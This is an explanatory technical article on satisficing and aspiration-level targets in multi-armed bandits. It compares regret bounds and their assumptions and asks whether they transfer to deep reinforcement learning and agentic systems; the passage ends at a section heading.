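# Do bandit results about satisficing hold for deep reinforcement learning and agentic systems?

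## Bandits, aspiration levels and the question of transfer

Satisficing means settling for an option that is good enough instead of searching for the best one. The economist Herbert Simon introduced the idea in the 1950s to describe how people and firms decide with limited knowledge. Machine-learning researchers have since studied it in the multi-armed bandit, a simple mathematical model of learning by trial and error. They found that in some bandits, the total loss of a learner with a modest target eventually stops growing, whereas the loss of a learner that insists on the best option keeps growing slowly.

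But a bandit problem has a short list of options, and each choice affects only the next reward. Most agents that people want to build move through many situations, work on long tasks and estimate values with neural networks. It isn't obvious that the advantages of satisficing in bandits hold for these agents, partly because "good enough" has meant at least three different things in the literature.

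### A bandit with three arms

Bandit problems are named after the one-armed bandit, a slot machine with a single lever. A K-armed bandit has K levers, or arms, each with its own unknown odds. In each round, the learner picks one arm, receives a random reward, and finds out nothing about the others.

A bandit might have three arms that pay 1 with probabilities 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and pay 0 otherwise. These probabilities are also the arms' expected rewards, or means. The learner doesn't know them and has to estimate them from averages, which are unreliable after only a few pulls. After five pulls of each arm, there is about a one in seven chance that the 0.6 arm has paid out more often than the 0.8 arm. More pulls make the averages more accurate only if the probabilities don't change. The standard bandit assumes stationarity, which means that each arm's reward distribution stays the same over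 time.

In each round, the learner can exploit by playing the arm that looks best so far, or explore by playing another arm to learn more. The lecture slides *Multi-Arm Bandit* compare this to choosing between a favourite restaurant and a new one.

Regret is the expected reward a learner loses by not always playing the best arm. In each round, the loss is the highest mean of any arm minus the mean of the arm the learner chose, and regret is the sum of these losses. Suppose three arms have means of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and the learner tries each arm ten times, then plays the 0.8 arm for the remaining 70 of 100 rounds. It loses 0.4 on each of the ten pulls of the 0.4 arm and 0.2 on each of the ten pulls of the 0.6 arm, for a regret of 6. The learner can't calculate this itself because, as Reverdy, Srivastava and Leonard (2015) point out in *Satisficing in multi-armed bandit problems*, the calculation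 requires knowing the true means.

### Simon's aspiration level

In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Herbert Simon objected to the economists' model of a chooser who knows every option, assigns a value to every outcome and picks the maximum. He saw no evidence that people do these computations when a choice is at all complex. He instead proposed a simple division of outcomes into satisfactory and unsatisfactory, with the boundary at what psychologists called the aspiration level.

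Simon's example is a house sale in which the seller regards $15,000 as acceptable. One objection is that the seller would still prefer $25,000 to $16,000. Simon's first answer was that offers may arrive one at a time, and the seller may have to accept or refuse each before seeing the next. The seller can then use the aspiration level to decide when to stop. The level can also change, rising when satisfactory offers are easy to find and falling when they are hard to find.

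Simon introduced the word "satisficing" a year later, in a follow-up paper. In *Satisficing*, Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs (2022) reduce his model to three steps: set an aspiration level, search until an option meets it, and adjust the level if none does within a fixed period.

In an appendix, Simon worked out the acceptance price that maximises the expected sale price in the house example. On any given day, it equals what the seller can expect to get by refusing that day's offers and continuing. A maximiser who knows the odds of all future offers would therefore also use a threshold. Simon argued that sellers don't know these odds, and instead use a rough threshold that they adjust as offers come in.

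Artinger and colleagues reviewed more than sixty years of research and concluded that the performance of satisficing depends on the setting. It typically does worse than optimising when the options, outcomes and probabilities are all known, but it can do very well when nobody can list the outcomes in advance or there are too many possibilities to compute. A bandit falls somewhere between these cases, since the learner has the full list of arms and lacks only the probabilities. On that reading, moving from bandits to a more uncertain or complex setting wouldn't necessarily make satisficing perform worse.

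*Regret Bounds for Satisficing in Multi-Armed Bandit Problems* (Michel, Hajiabolhassan and Ortner, 2023) uses the aspiration level to measure performance. Its satisficing regret is the sum of expected shortfalls below a fixed target. Each pull of an arm whose expected reward is below the target adds the difference, and a pull of any other arm adds zero. Papers write the target as S, M or σ; this section uses ℵ (the Hebrew letter aleph), as in *Aspiration-based Q-learning*.

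With ℵ = 0.6 in the three-arm example, the same 100 rounds that produced a regret of 6 produce a satisficing regret of 2, because only the ten pulls of the 0.4 arm count. If the learner settles on the 0.6 arm for the last 70 rounds instead of the 0.8 arm, its satisficing regret is still 2, but its ordinary regret rises to 20 and keeps growing by 0.2 a round. A flat satisficing regret is therefore good news only for someone who doesn't mind the difference between 0.6 and 0.8.

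A target is attainable if at least one option meets it in expectation, which Michel and colleagues call the realizable case. With these arms, a target of 0.6 is attainable but 0.9 is not, so with a target of 0.9 the satisficing regret grows every round whatever the learner does. An option's gap is the distance between its expected reward and the target. When the target is 0.6, the 0.4 arm has a gap of 0.2. The 0.6 arm has no gap, which makes it hard to judge because its observed average will keep drifting above and below the target by chance.

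The target can also apply to each reward instead of the mean, and Reverdy and colleagues treat both versions. For example, an arm that always gives a reward of 0.6 has the same mean as an arm that gives 1 with probability 0.6 and 0 otherwise. With a target of 0.5 for each reward, the first arm always succeeds, but the second fails 40% of the time. Unless otherwise stated, ℵ applies to the mean.

### Three meanings of "good enough"

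*Satisficing and Substantive Values* (Hurka, 2014) distinguishes two senses of satisficing: accepting outcomes above an absolute threshold, and accepting outcomes reasonably close to the best available. Bandit researchers use both senses, and work on AI safety has added a third, in which exceeding the target is as much of a miss as falling short. Below, a satisficing rule accepts any option whose expected reward is at least ℵ, while an exact-target rule tries to make its expected reward equal ℵ. A near-optimality tolerance accepts any option within a set distance of the best one. A maximising rule seeks the highest expected reward.

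With full knowledge of the means, the rules choose as follows.

| Rule | Arms at 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 | With a new arm at 0.95 | Without the 0.6 arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximising | 0.8 | 0.95 | 0.8 |
| Satisficing, ℵ = 0.6 | 0.6 or 0.8 | 0.6, 0.8 or 0.95 | 0.8 |
| Exact-target, ℵ = 0.6 | 0.6, or any mixture that averages 0.6 | 0.6, or any mixture that averages 0.6 | 0.4 and 0.8, half the time each |
| Near-optimality tolerance of 0.2 | 0.6 or 0.8 | 0.8 or 0.95 | 0.8 |

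With the original arms, the satisficing rule and the tolerance of 0.2 accept the same options, because 0.8 − 0.2 happens to be 0.6. With the new arm, they differ, because the 0.6 arm still meets the fixed target but is no longer within 0.2 of the best arm. A learner can check whether an arm meets a fixed target by playing that arm alone, but it needs some information about all the other arms to tell whether an arm is near-optimal.

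Background knowledge can sometimes fill that gap. In *Satisficing in Time-Sensitive Bandit Learning*, Russo and Van Roy (2018) consider a huge number of arms whose fixed rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The best of so many arms is almost certainly close to 1, so a learner that aims to get within 0.05 of the best can take the first arm with a reward of at least 0.95. Finding one takes about twenty tries on average, whether there are a thousand arms or a million. The near-optimality tolerance has become an absolute target, but only because the learner was given the range of rewards in advance.

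Russo and Van Roy also use the term "satisficing regret" but define it differently, so two papers' bounds on satisficing regret can apply to different quantities. Russo and Van Roy measure regret against a benchmark set a fixed distance below the best arm, and they let rewards above the benchmark cancel earlier losses. With a tolerance of 0.2, each pull of the 0.8 arm would lower regret by 0.2 (before discounting) under their definition but leave it unchanged under Michel and colleagues' definition.

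Exact targets make the most sense where more isn't better. *Aspiration-based designs 2. Formal framework, basic algorithm* describes a household that eats 21 apples a week and likes to keep five spare. If it has nine apples left, its robot should buy 17. Buying 60 would be a mistake, though a satisficing rule would allow it. The SatisfIA project, based at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, studies goals of this kind because its members think it unsafe to have a powerful system maximize an imperfect measure. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) extends the approach to goals with several measures at once.

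An exact-target rule can score badly on satisficing regret even when it meets its target. In the earlier case without the 0.6 arm, the rule picks the 0.4 and 0.8 arms with equal probability, so its average reward is exactly the target of 0.6. But Michel and colleagues' proofs count the shortfall from every pull of an arm below the target, and by that measure the rule incurs an average of 0.1 satisficing regret per round indefinitely. A theorem about one kind of rule therefore can't be assumed to hold for the other, even within a bandit.

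### From single choices to long tasks

Simon saw that a choice may change what later choices are worth. He suggested splitting each payoff into two parts, the immediate reward and the "position" in which the choice leaves the chooser for the future. Modern reinforcement learning similarly splits the value of an action into its immediate reward and the value of the state that follows.

The standard model in reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process (MDP). At each step the agent is in some state and takes an action, which together determine the probabilities of the next state and the reward. A bandit is an MDP with only one state. A policy assigns an action, or a set of probabilities over actions, to every state.

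The return is the total reward the agent collects, often with later rewards counting for less. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much less. The discounted return is the first reward, plus γ times the second, plus γ² times the third, and so on. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 at the third step adds 0.81 to the return.

The action value Q(s,a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and then following a given policy, so it depends on what the agent does later. For example, the apple shopper can walk to the market, which always gets it there in time, or take public transport, which does so with probability 2/3. At the market, it can buy one or two packs of three apples. If its policy is to buy two packs, walking is worth 6 apples and public transport 4. If its policy is to buy one, the values are 3 and 2.

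In an MDP, whether an action is good enough depends on what the agent does afterwards, whereas a bandit arm has a single mean that can be compared with the target. For example, taking public transport meets a target of 3 apples if the agent will buy two packs later, but not otherwise. A target for the whole task therefore doesn't translate directly into a test for each action.

Q-learning estimates action values from experience. After each step, the agent adds the reward it just received to γ times the highest estimated action value in the next state. It then moves its old estimate for the action it took a little way towards this sum. If the old estimate was 2, the reward was 1, γ is 0.9 and the highest next value is 3, the sum is 3.7, and a learning rate of 0.1 moves the estimate from 2 to 2.17. Ordinary Q-learning has maximisation built in, since the sum is calculated as if the agent will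 next take the action with the highest estimated value.

A table of such estimates works for a shopping trip but not for a video game, which has far too many states. Function approximation replaces the table with a fitted model that estimates values for states the agent has never visited. A deep Q-network (DQN) uses a neural network as that model.

### What it would mean for a finding to transfer

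External validity is the degree to which a finding from one setting holds in a different one. Unlike an experimental finding, a theorem is guaranteed to hold wherever its assumptions do. Where an assumption fails, the guarantee is lost, but the benefit may well survive in a weaker form, and someone has to test whether it does.

Researchers treat the question of transfer as unsettled. In a summary of their bandit results, Michel and colleagues name the extension to more complex reinforcement learning as the remaining challenge. Hajiabolhassan and Ortner say in *Online Regret Bounds for Satisficing in MDPs* that many tasks have plenty of good solutions and no clear best one, which is a reason for hope. But *Aspiration-based Q-learning* describes algorithms that showed promise in bandits and fell short in more complex environments. Those algorithms aimed for an exact target, though, so their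 results are weak evidence against a satisficing rule that only has to reach ℵ or more.

The type of finding also matters. Some results concern learning efficiency, such as how much exploration a target saves. Others concern accuracy, meaning whether the agent's return ends up where the designer set it. Still others concern protection from a flawed reward. The lecture notes *Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025) open with this last issue as the King Midas problem, in which an agent gets what the designer specified and not what the designer wanted. A target could save exploration in a large MDP without limiting the damage from a bad reward, or the reverse. Bandit regret bounds address only learning efficiency, and they assume that the measured reward is the right one.

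Five differences stand between the textbook bandit and a deployed agent:

1. The reward scale is unknown. In the three-arm example ℵ = 0.6 came for free, on a scale from 0 to 1. A designer with a new task may have no idea what return is attainable, and can easily set a target that nothing meets or that almost everything does.
2. Things change over time. An arm that was good enough last month may not be now, and a learner that has stopped exploring may also have missed a better one.
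3. There are many states and long horizons. The agent has to find a good policy, not a good arm, and has to keep track of its target as rewards come in.
4. Values are approximate. A maximising rule can live with estimates that are all too low, as long as they rank the actions correctly. A rule that compares estimates with ℵ needs the numbers themselves to be about right.
5. Rules are learned. In the bandit papers a person writes down when to stop searching. A language-model agent gets its way of choosing from training, and nobody can read off from the training target whether it satisfices.

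## State the bandit finding and list its assumptions

Several theorems show that a satisficer's loss can stop growing, but they cover different rules and count losses in different ways. Their background is a 1985 proof by Tze Leung Lai and Herbert Robbins that if a maximising rule has to work well on every bandit, its regret must keep growing for as long as it runs.

### Why a maximiser's loss keeps growing

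Reverdy and colleagues give Lai and Robbins' bound as a minimum number of pulls. In T rounds, the learner must pull each inferior arm at least about (log T)/D times, where log is the natural logarithm and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much that arm's reward distribution differs from the best arm's.

In the three-arm bandit with means of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, D is 0.38 for the 0.4 arm and 0.10 for the 0.6 arm, so the learner needs roughly 2.6 log T pulls of the 0.4 arm and 9.6 log T pulls of the 0.6 arm. Each pull of the 0.4 arm loses 0.4 on average, and each pull of the 0.6 arm loses 0.2. Regret therefore grows at about 3 log T, which is 20 after a thousand rounds and 41 after a million. The bound describes very long runs, so the figure for a thousand rounds is only a rough guide.

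The growth never ends because a learner that stops pulling an arm also stops getting evidence about it. Suppose a fourth arm has a mean of 0.9. If the learner gives up on arms after a fixed number of disappointing pulls, there is a fixed chance that early bad luck makes it abandon the 0.9 arm and lose 0.1 in every later round by playing the 0.8 arm. The total loss from this mistake grows with the length of the run, so in longer runs the learner has to make the mistake less likely by going back to arms it doubts. Each extra pull cuts the chance of a mistake by a roughly constant factor, so the number of pulls needed grows only with the logarithm of T.

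A target can change this by giving the learner information, for example that no second arm is worth looking for. It can also make the learner indifferent between arms that are good enough. If 0.8 is already enough, missing a 0.9 arm does not count as a loss.

### Being sure enough

Reverdy and colleagues split satisficing into two conditions, named after the words it combines, "satisfy" and "suffice". An arm satisfies if its mean is at least ℵ. The agent's confidence suffices if it assigns a probability above 1 − δ to the arm satisfying. Under their definition, the agent incurs satisficing regret only when it plays an arm whose mean is below ℵ and its confidence in that arm doesn't suffice.

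With δ = 0, the agent requires certainty, which it can't get in finite time, so it never stops exploring. Reverdy and colleagues prove that their rule's regret in this case grows no faster than log T. With δ > 0, the regret is bounded. Their rule for δ > 0 gives each arm an optimistic estimate, equal to the estimated mean plus a margin that depends on δ and shrinks as the agent plays the arm. The agent may play any arm whose optimistic estimate reaches ℵ. If no arm's does, it plays the arm with the highest optimistic estimate.

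The proof assumes Gaussian (bell-shaped) rewards whose variance σ² the agent knows. If an arm's mean is Δ below the target, the number of pulls that count against the agent is less than 4σ²z²/Δ² + 1, where z is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability 1 − δ/3. For σ = 0.5, Δ = 0.2 and δ = 0.05, the bound is about 114 pulls, however long the run. Lowering δ to 0.01 raises it to about 185. The same rules work for a target on each single reward if the agent first subtracts that target from the reward and divides by the arm's standard deviation.

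But this result depends partly on how regret is defined. Suppose ℵ = 0.6 and an agent with δ = 0.05 is 96% sure, wrongly, that the 0.4 arm meets the target. Each pull falls 0.2 short of the target on average, but the measure records no regret. Tamatsukuri and Takahashi (2018), in *Guaranteed satisficing and finite regret*, point out that Reverdy and colleagues got finite regret by changing its definition. Their own result keeps the ordinary definition but relies on a well-informed target.

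### A target between the two best arms

Tamatsukuri and Takahashi's rule is called Risk-sensitive Satisficing (RS). It gives each arm the value

RS_i = n_i(E_i − ℵ),

where n_i is the number of times the agent has played arm i and E_i is the arm's average reward so far. The agent always plays the arm with the highest value.

In their example, ℵ = 0.7. One arm has averaged 0.4 over seven pulls and another 0.6 over two. The arms' values are 7 × (0.4 − 0.7) = −2.1 and 2 × (0.6 − 0.7) = −0.2, so the agent plays the second arm. The choice depends on the number of pulls as well as the average. If the second arm had averaged 0.6 over 30 pulls, its value would be −3 and the agent would play the first arm instead. As long as no arm's average meets the target, RS favours arms with few pulls, since one of them might be better than it looks.

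With ℵ = 0.3, both arms look satisfactory, and their values are now 0.7 and 0.6. The agent switches to the first arm despite its lower average, because seven pulls are better evidence than two.

The formula can be read as a running total. Each pull adds the reward to the arm's value and subtracts the target, ℵ, so on average the value changes by the arm's mean reward minus ℵ. In the three-arm bandit with ℵ = 0.7, the 0.8 arm gains an average of 0.1 per pull, the 0.6 arm loses 0.1 and the 0.4 arm loses 0.3. An arm's value changes only when the agent plays it. Once the 0.8 arm's value is well above the others, the agent is unlikely to switch to another arm.

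UCB1, a standard maximising rule, instead adds an uncertainty bonus to each arm's average reward. The bonus grows without limit while an arm goes unplayed, so UCB1 eventually tries every arm again. These repeated tries produce the log T term in its regret.

Tamatsukuri and Takahashi prove two propositions about RS for rewards of 0 or 1. The first is that if at least one arm's mean is above ℵ, the agent will eventually play only such arms. The second is that its ordinary regret stays finite when ℵ is halfway between the best and second-best means. Each inferior arm adds at most

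(μ* − μ_i)(1/2 + 4σ²/(μ* − μ₂)²),

where μ* and μ₂ are the two highest means, μ_i is the arm's own mean and σ² is the larger of its variance and the best arm's. For the three-arm bandit the halfway point is 0.7, and the bound comes to 14.7 for a run of any length.

Tamatsukuri and Takahashi admit in a footnote that their second proof treats the number of pulls of each arm as fixed, although it depends on earlier rewards, and treats the trials as independent. The exact bound could therefore be wrong, and they rely on simulations to support it. They simulated 1,000 runs with two arms that gave a reward with probabilities 0.501 and 0.499. By the millionth round, RS was choosing the better arm almost every time, and its regret stayed below the bound.

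The general phenomenon is better established. Michel and colleagues explain that Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues had already proved in 2013, for a different rule, that regret can be constant if the learner has a reference value that separates the best arm from the rest.

Satisficing with such a target is the same as maximising, since only the best arm meets it. Tamatsukuri and Takahashi call this a type of "cheating", because an agent doesn't normally know any number between the means of the two best arms. They rightly add that finding the best arm is still a real problem for an agent that has the number. But a maximiser with the same number could also escape Lai and Robbins' bound, so the finite regret isn't evidence that satisficing beats maximising when both have the same information.

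### Any attainable target

Michel and colleagues allow any target below the best mean, including one that several arms meet, but they bound satisficing regret instead of ordinary regret. Their simplest algorithm, Simple-Sat, plays every arm once. After that, it plays the arm with the highest average if that average is at least the target ℵ, and a random arm otherwise.

Let Δ_i be the gap between ℵ and the mean of an arm below it, and let Δ* be the distance by which the best arm exceeds ℵ. Each arm below the target then adds at most

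Δ_i + 2/Δ_i + 2Δ_i/Δ*²

to the satisficing regret. The first term pays for the opening pull. The second covers the rounds in which a bad arm looks good, and the third covers the rounds in which the best arm looks bad and the algorithm plays at random.

None of these terms depends on T, because a satisficer corrects its mistakes by continuing to play. If it settles on an arm that is below ℵ, each further pull tends to move the arm's average towards its true mean, until the average drops below the target. The chance that an average is still misleading after n pulls shrinks exponentially with n, so the expected number of misleading rounds is finite. A maximiser that has settled on the second-best arm can't correct its mistake this way, because it would have to play the best arm to learn that it is better.

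The learner has to keep checking. Michel and colleagues note that exploring for a while and then committing to one arm for good doesn't work, because there is always a small chance that the arm is a bad one, which makes the expected loss grow in proportion to T.

A constant bound can also be large. For the three-arm bandit, it is about 22 with ℵ = 0.5, 107 with ℵ = 0.7 and 11,600 with ℵ = 0.79, which is just below the best arm's mean reward. With ℵ = 0.7, a learner that picked arms at random would take about 800 rounds to lose 107. Over a shorter run, the bound is therefore higher than the loss from random play.

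Tamatsukuri and Takahashi's simulations suggest that loose mathematics doesn't fully explain this. One rule they compared with RS was almost the same as Simple-Sat, and its regret climbed quickly in a bandit with 100 arms and ℵ halfway between the two best means. Only one arm was above the target, so random search took a long time to find it.

The maximiser's loss isn't always large, either. With ℵ = 0.5, only pulls of the 0.4 arm count, and Lai and Robbins' bound implies that a maximiser's satisficing regret grows at a minimum of about 0.26 log T, which is only 3.6 after a million rounds. This is a minimum, while Simple-Sat's 22 is a maximum, so the two can't be fairly compared directly. Michel and colleagues' satisficing algorithm did beat the standard ones in their experiments, but the theorem alone doesn't show that satisficing does better over any particular number of rounds.

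Simple-Sat also fails completely if no arm meets the target, since it ends up playing at random almost all the time. SAT-UCB, the main algorithm of Michel and colleagues, deals with this by choosing as follows in each round:

1. If any arm's average is at least ℵ, play one of those arms.
2. Otherwise, give each arm an optimistic estimate, as UCB1 does. If any of these estimates is at least ℵ, play one of those arms at random.
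3. Otherwise, play the arm with the highest optimistic estimate.

If the best mean is above ℵ, SAT-UCB's satisficing regret is constant, with the same bound as Simple-Sat's except that the 2 in the last term becomes a 7. If the best mean is at or below ℵ, its ordinary regret grows as log T. A learner that sets its target too high therefore loses the guarantee of constant regret but still learns about as well as a good maximiser. Michel and colleagues also tried a version without the second step, which did better in experiments, but they couldn't prove that its satisficing regret is constant.

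Their theorem contradicts an earlier claim by Reverdy and colleagues that with δ = 0 the satisficing regret of any algorithm must grow at least as fast as log T. Reverdy and colleagues took this bound from a problem in which the learner plays m arms at a time and has to find the m best, and they set m to the number of arms that meet the target. But a satisficer only has to find one such arm. With ℵ = 0.5 in the three-arm bandit, a learner that has found the 0.8 arm doesn't need to know whether the 0.6 arm also meets the target. The logarithmic upper bound that Reverdy and colleagues proved for their own algorithm still holds, but it doesn't prevent other algorithms from doing better.

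### What the target tells the learner

The two kinds of constant regret have different sources. When ℵ lies between the two best means, the benefit comes from information. Michel and colleagues cite later work by Aurélien Garivier and colleagues showing that knowing the best arm's mean is enough for constant ordinary regret, even if the learner doesn't know how much lower the other arms' means are.

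When several arms meet the target, a satisficer benefits mostly because it doesn't have to decide which of them is best. If the target is 0.5 and two arms have mean rewards of 0.6 and 0.8, a satisficer can choose either. A maximiser still has to work out which is better, and knowing that some arm exceeds 0.5 won't help it much.

The target still needs a source, which is sometimes an outside requirement, such as a cloud service's commitment to answer 99% of requests within a set time. But the constant bounds also require that some option achieves the target, and an outside requirement doesn't guarantee that.

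### Testing one candidate at a time

SAT-UCB is slow to rule out arms that are only slightly below the target. If an arm's mean is 0.001 too low, detecting this takes on the order of a million pulls, which add up to a total shortfall of about 1,000. A shop that can charge any price within a range has infinitely many arms, some of which may be below the target by arbitrarily small amounts, so the bound on the total shortfall becomes useless.

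Feng, Ma and Zhu (2024), in *Satisficing Regret Minimization in Bandits*, solved this with an algorithm called SELECT. It works in stages, and for an ordinary bandit with K arms, stage i goes like this:

1. **Oracle.** For 4^i rounds, SELECT runs a standard maximising algorithm, which Feng and colleagues call the learning oracle. It then picks one of these rounds at random, and the arm played in that round becomes the candidate. The oracle's average regret per round shrinks in longer runs, so later stages tend to produce better candidates.
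2. **Forced sampling.** SELECT plays the candidate another 4^i times, whatever the rewards.
3. **Lower-confidence test.** SELECT keeps playing the candidate for as long as a cautious estimate of its mean is at least ℵ. The cautious estimate is the average of the n rewards from steps 2 and 3, minus √(4 log n / n). When it falls below ℵ, the next stage begins.

Suppose ℵ = 0.6 and the candidate is the 0.8 arm. In stage 4, forced sampling gives 256 rewards and the margin is 0.29, so the cautious estimate is about 0.51, below ℵ. SELECT will usually reject the arm, even though it is a good one. In stage 5, there are 1,024 rewards and the margin is 0.16, so the estimate rises to about 0.64. SELECT will usually keep the arm, possibly for the rest of the run.

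SELECT drops an arm unless the evidence is clearly in its favour, which is a stricter test than SAT-UCB's rule of keeping an arm until the evidence counts against it. An arm whose mean is only 0.001 below the target ℵ will normally fail SELECT's test straight after forced sampling. Feng and colleagues show that SELECT drops any arm below the target after about one extra pull on average, so their bound doesn't need a gap between ℵ and the arms below it.

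The bound requires the best arm to exceed the target ℵ, because SELECT keeps rejecting good arms until its margin is smaller than the distance Δ* between the best arm and the target. For K arms, satisficing regret is at most about K/Δ*, ignoring logarithmic factors, and Feng and colleagues prove that no algorithm can do much better in the worst case. They have similar results for infinite sets of arms whose rewards vary smoothly. When the target is unattainable, SELECT's ordinary regret is about the same as the oracle's.

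All these bounds apply to averages over many possible runs, and a single run of SELECT can do much worse. Feng and colleagues show that the chance of a loss proportional to T, though small, doesn't shrink as fast as they would like. One reason is that each stage is four times as long as the one before, so an unlucky late stage causes a large loss. Their modified version, SELECT-LITE, has stages that grow more slowly and a more cautious test. It makes very large losses much rarer and keeps the average loss constant. This combination is impossible with ordinary regret, because earlier work had shown that any algorithm with logarithmic regret has a substantial risk of very large losses.

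### When pulls use up a budget

In a standard bandit, a bad pull lowers only that round's reward. *Satisficing Regret Minimization in Bandits with Knapsacks* (Feng, Ma and Zhu, 2026) later dropped part of this assumption. In its model, each pull also uses limited resources, such as stock or computing time, and once any of them runs out, the learner can only play an arm that gives no reward.

Ordinary regret can now be zero while satisficing regret keeps growing. In their example, one arm gives a reward of 1 and uses one unit of the resource, while the other gives no reward and uses none. There are T/2 units for T rounds. The learner alternates between the arms and collects T/2, the maximum possible. But with ℵ = 1/4, each of the T/2 rounds on the zero-reward arm adds 1/4 to satisficing regret, for a total of T/8.

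The learner could instead toss a coin each round to decide which arm to play. Feng and colleagues count the expected reward of the coin toss, which is 1/2 every round, so there is no shortfall. But the learner may by chance play the arm that uses more of the resource too often and run out early, and the expected number of rounds without any resource grows with T.

SELECTwK extends SELECT to problems with resource budgets. It reserves roughly √T units of each resource, averages the oracle's choices into a single random mixture of arms, and adds a little of the empty arm to that mixture. It then tests resource use along with reward. If some mixture meets the target within the budget, satisficing regret is constant. This result requires a budget that grows in proportion to T, and the constant is generally larger than SELECT's. Matching SELECT's dependence on Δ* also requires the oracle to spread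 its rewards fairly evenly over time.

### Near-optimal and soon

Russo and Van Roy ask how much a learner loses when early rewards matter more than late ones. They use a near-optimality tolerance and discount the loss in round t by γ^t. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, discounted regret is finite under any rule, because it is at most 1/(1 − γ). They show that satisficing can make it much smaller.

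The comparison is with Thompson sampling, a popular rule that draws a random guess at each arm's value from the learner's current beliefs and plays the arm with the highest guess. In the example with a huge number of arms, some untried arm almost always gets a higher guess than the best arm found so far. The learner therefore tries a new arm every round and loses 1/2 in reward per round on average, or 1/(2(1 − γ)) in total.

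Satisficing Thompson sampling looks for the first arm within a tolerance ε of the best. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, it finds one after about nine failures, which together lose roughly 5. It then loses 0.05 per round on average, which adds at most another 5 after discounting. Its total loss is about 10, compared with 50 for ordinary Thompson sampling. In general, the best tolerance keeps the total loss to at most 1/√(1 − γ). For γ = 0.9999, that limit is 100, while ordinary Thompson sampling loses 5,000.

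Russo and Van Roy explain the saving in terms of information. To identify the best of a million equally promising arms, a learner needs about 20 bits, and more arms would require more. To identify the first arm within 0.05 of the best, it needs about 5.7 bits however many arms there are. Their general theorem bounds satisficing regret by

√(Γ·I/(1 − γ²)),

where I is the information needed to identify a good-enough action and Γ measures how much reward the learner gives up to gain information about it. This covers far more than independent arms, including problems in which one arm's reward says something about another's. But the learner needs a correct prior, meaning that its initial beliefs must match the way the problem's unknown quantities actually arise.

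### The assumptions behind each result

The table shows which assumptions each proof uses. A known scale means the learner knows something in advance about the size or spread of rewards. Most of the proofs use this to set the width of the safety margin around an average. The gap column shows whether the bound gets worse as arms get closer to ℵ, and on which side of ℵ this happens.

Every result in the table depends on stationarity. *On the Peril of (Even a Little) Nonstationarity in Satisficing Regret Minimization* (Zhang, Zhu and Xie, 2026) proves that a single unannounced change in the arms' means rules out constant satisficing regret in general, even if some arm always meets the target.

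Rewards are independent if luck on one pull has no effect on luck on the next. If an arm's luck came in streaks of ten, 100 pulls would give only about as much evidence as ten independent ones, and the safety margins would be much too narrow. A weaker condition is enough for SELECT: the expected reward of the next pull must equal the arm's mean, whatever has happened so far.

Mistakes are reversible if a bad choice doesn't change the learner's later options. Averages are exact if each option has its own average, which approaches the true mean with more pulls and doesn't change when the learner plays another option.

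| Finding | Known scale | Attainable target | Gap | Stationarity | Independent rewards | Reversible mistakes | Exact averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverdy and colleagues: bounded regret with δ > 0 | Yes, reward variance | Yes | Yes, below ℵ | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Tamatsukuri and Takahashi: finite ordinary regret with RS | Yes, midpoint of the two best means | Yes, by the best arm only | Yes, both sides | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
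| Michel and colleagues: constant satisficing regret with SAT-UCB | Yes, limit on noise | Yes | Yes, both sides | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Michel and colleagues: logarithmic ordinary regret with SAT-UCB | Yes, limit on noise | No | No, uses distances from the best arm | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Feng and colleagues: constant satisficing regret with SELECT | Yes, rewards from 0 to 1 | Yes | Yes, above ℵ only | Yes | Only the weaker condition | Yes | Yes, for the candidate |
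| Feng and colleagues: constant satisficing regret with SELECTwK | Yes, rewards and resource use from 0 to 1 | Yes, within the budget | Yes, above ℵ only | Yes | Yes | Partly, as spent resources don't return | Yes, for the candidate mixture |
| Russo and Van Roy: lower discounted regret | Yes, a correct prior | No, some arm is always near-optimal | No | Yes | Yes, given the arms' true values | Yes | No, uses exact Bayesian beliefs |

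## Set the target when the reward scale is unknown

Suppose two arms have mean rewards of 0.5 and 0.8 and the target is ℵ = 0.6, so only the second arm meets the target. Adding 0.2 to every reward raises the means to 0.7 and 1.0, so both arms meet the target, though the second is still the best.

| Change to every reward | Means | Maximising rule picks | Arms that meet ℵ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
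| None | 0.5 and 0.8 | Second | Second |
| Add 0.2 | 0.7 and 1.0 | Second | Both |
| Halve | 0.25 and 0.4 | Second | Neither |

A designer who knows about the change can apply the same change to ℵ, so that 0.6 becomes 0.8 in the second row and 0.3 in the third. Setting ℵ becomes a problem when the designer doesn't know the scale, or when part of the learning code changes it during training.

Shifting every reward by a constant changes values more in longer tasks. In an endless task, adding a constant c to every reward changes every discounted value by c/(1 − γ), as Naik, Wan and colleagues (2024) explain in *Reward Centering*. With γ = 0.99, adding 0.2 to each reward raises every action value by 20, which may be far more than the difference in value between a good action and a bad one.

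### Where a maximiser is sensitive too

A constant bonus per step leaves the maximiser's choice unchanged only if the agent can't affect how long the task lasts. If it can, the bonus gives it a reason to keep going. *DERAIL* (2020), a set of small diagnostic tasks, includes two whose rewards differ only by a constant of 2. In both, the agent can shuttle between two states until time runs out or move to a third state that ends the episode. It should keep shuttling if the reward is +1 per step and leave at once if it is −1.

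This happens in practice when an agent learns its reward from demonstrations. In every environment tested in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020), agents with always-positive rewards failed to learn the task, and their episodes always ran to the time limit.

Shifting or rescaling rewards can also impair a maximiser's learning, even when the best policy stays the same. Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks*, added 100 to every reward in a set of simulated robot tasks. In one version of HalfCheetah, a running task, four standard algorithms lost between 55% and 96% of their advantage over a random policy. Luo (2026), in *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience*, multiplied rewards by 1,000. The standard algorithm A2C then scored 0.002, where 1 is the best possible,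 but scored 0.996 with a normalisation method called PopArt. When Luo divided rewards by 1,000, A2C scored close to zero both with and without PopArt.

A badly scaled reward can make learning hard for a maximiser too, but a better algorithm can solve that problem. If a satisficer's target is misplaced, better learning only helps it meet the wrong standard of success.

### A target that no arm meets

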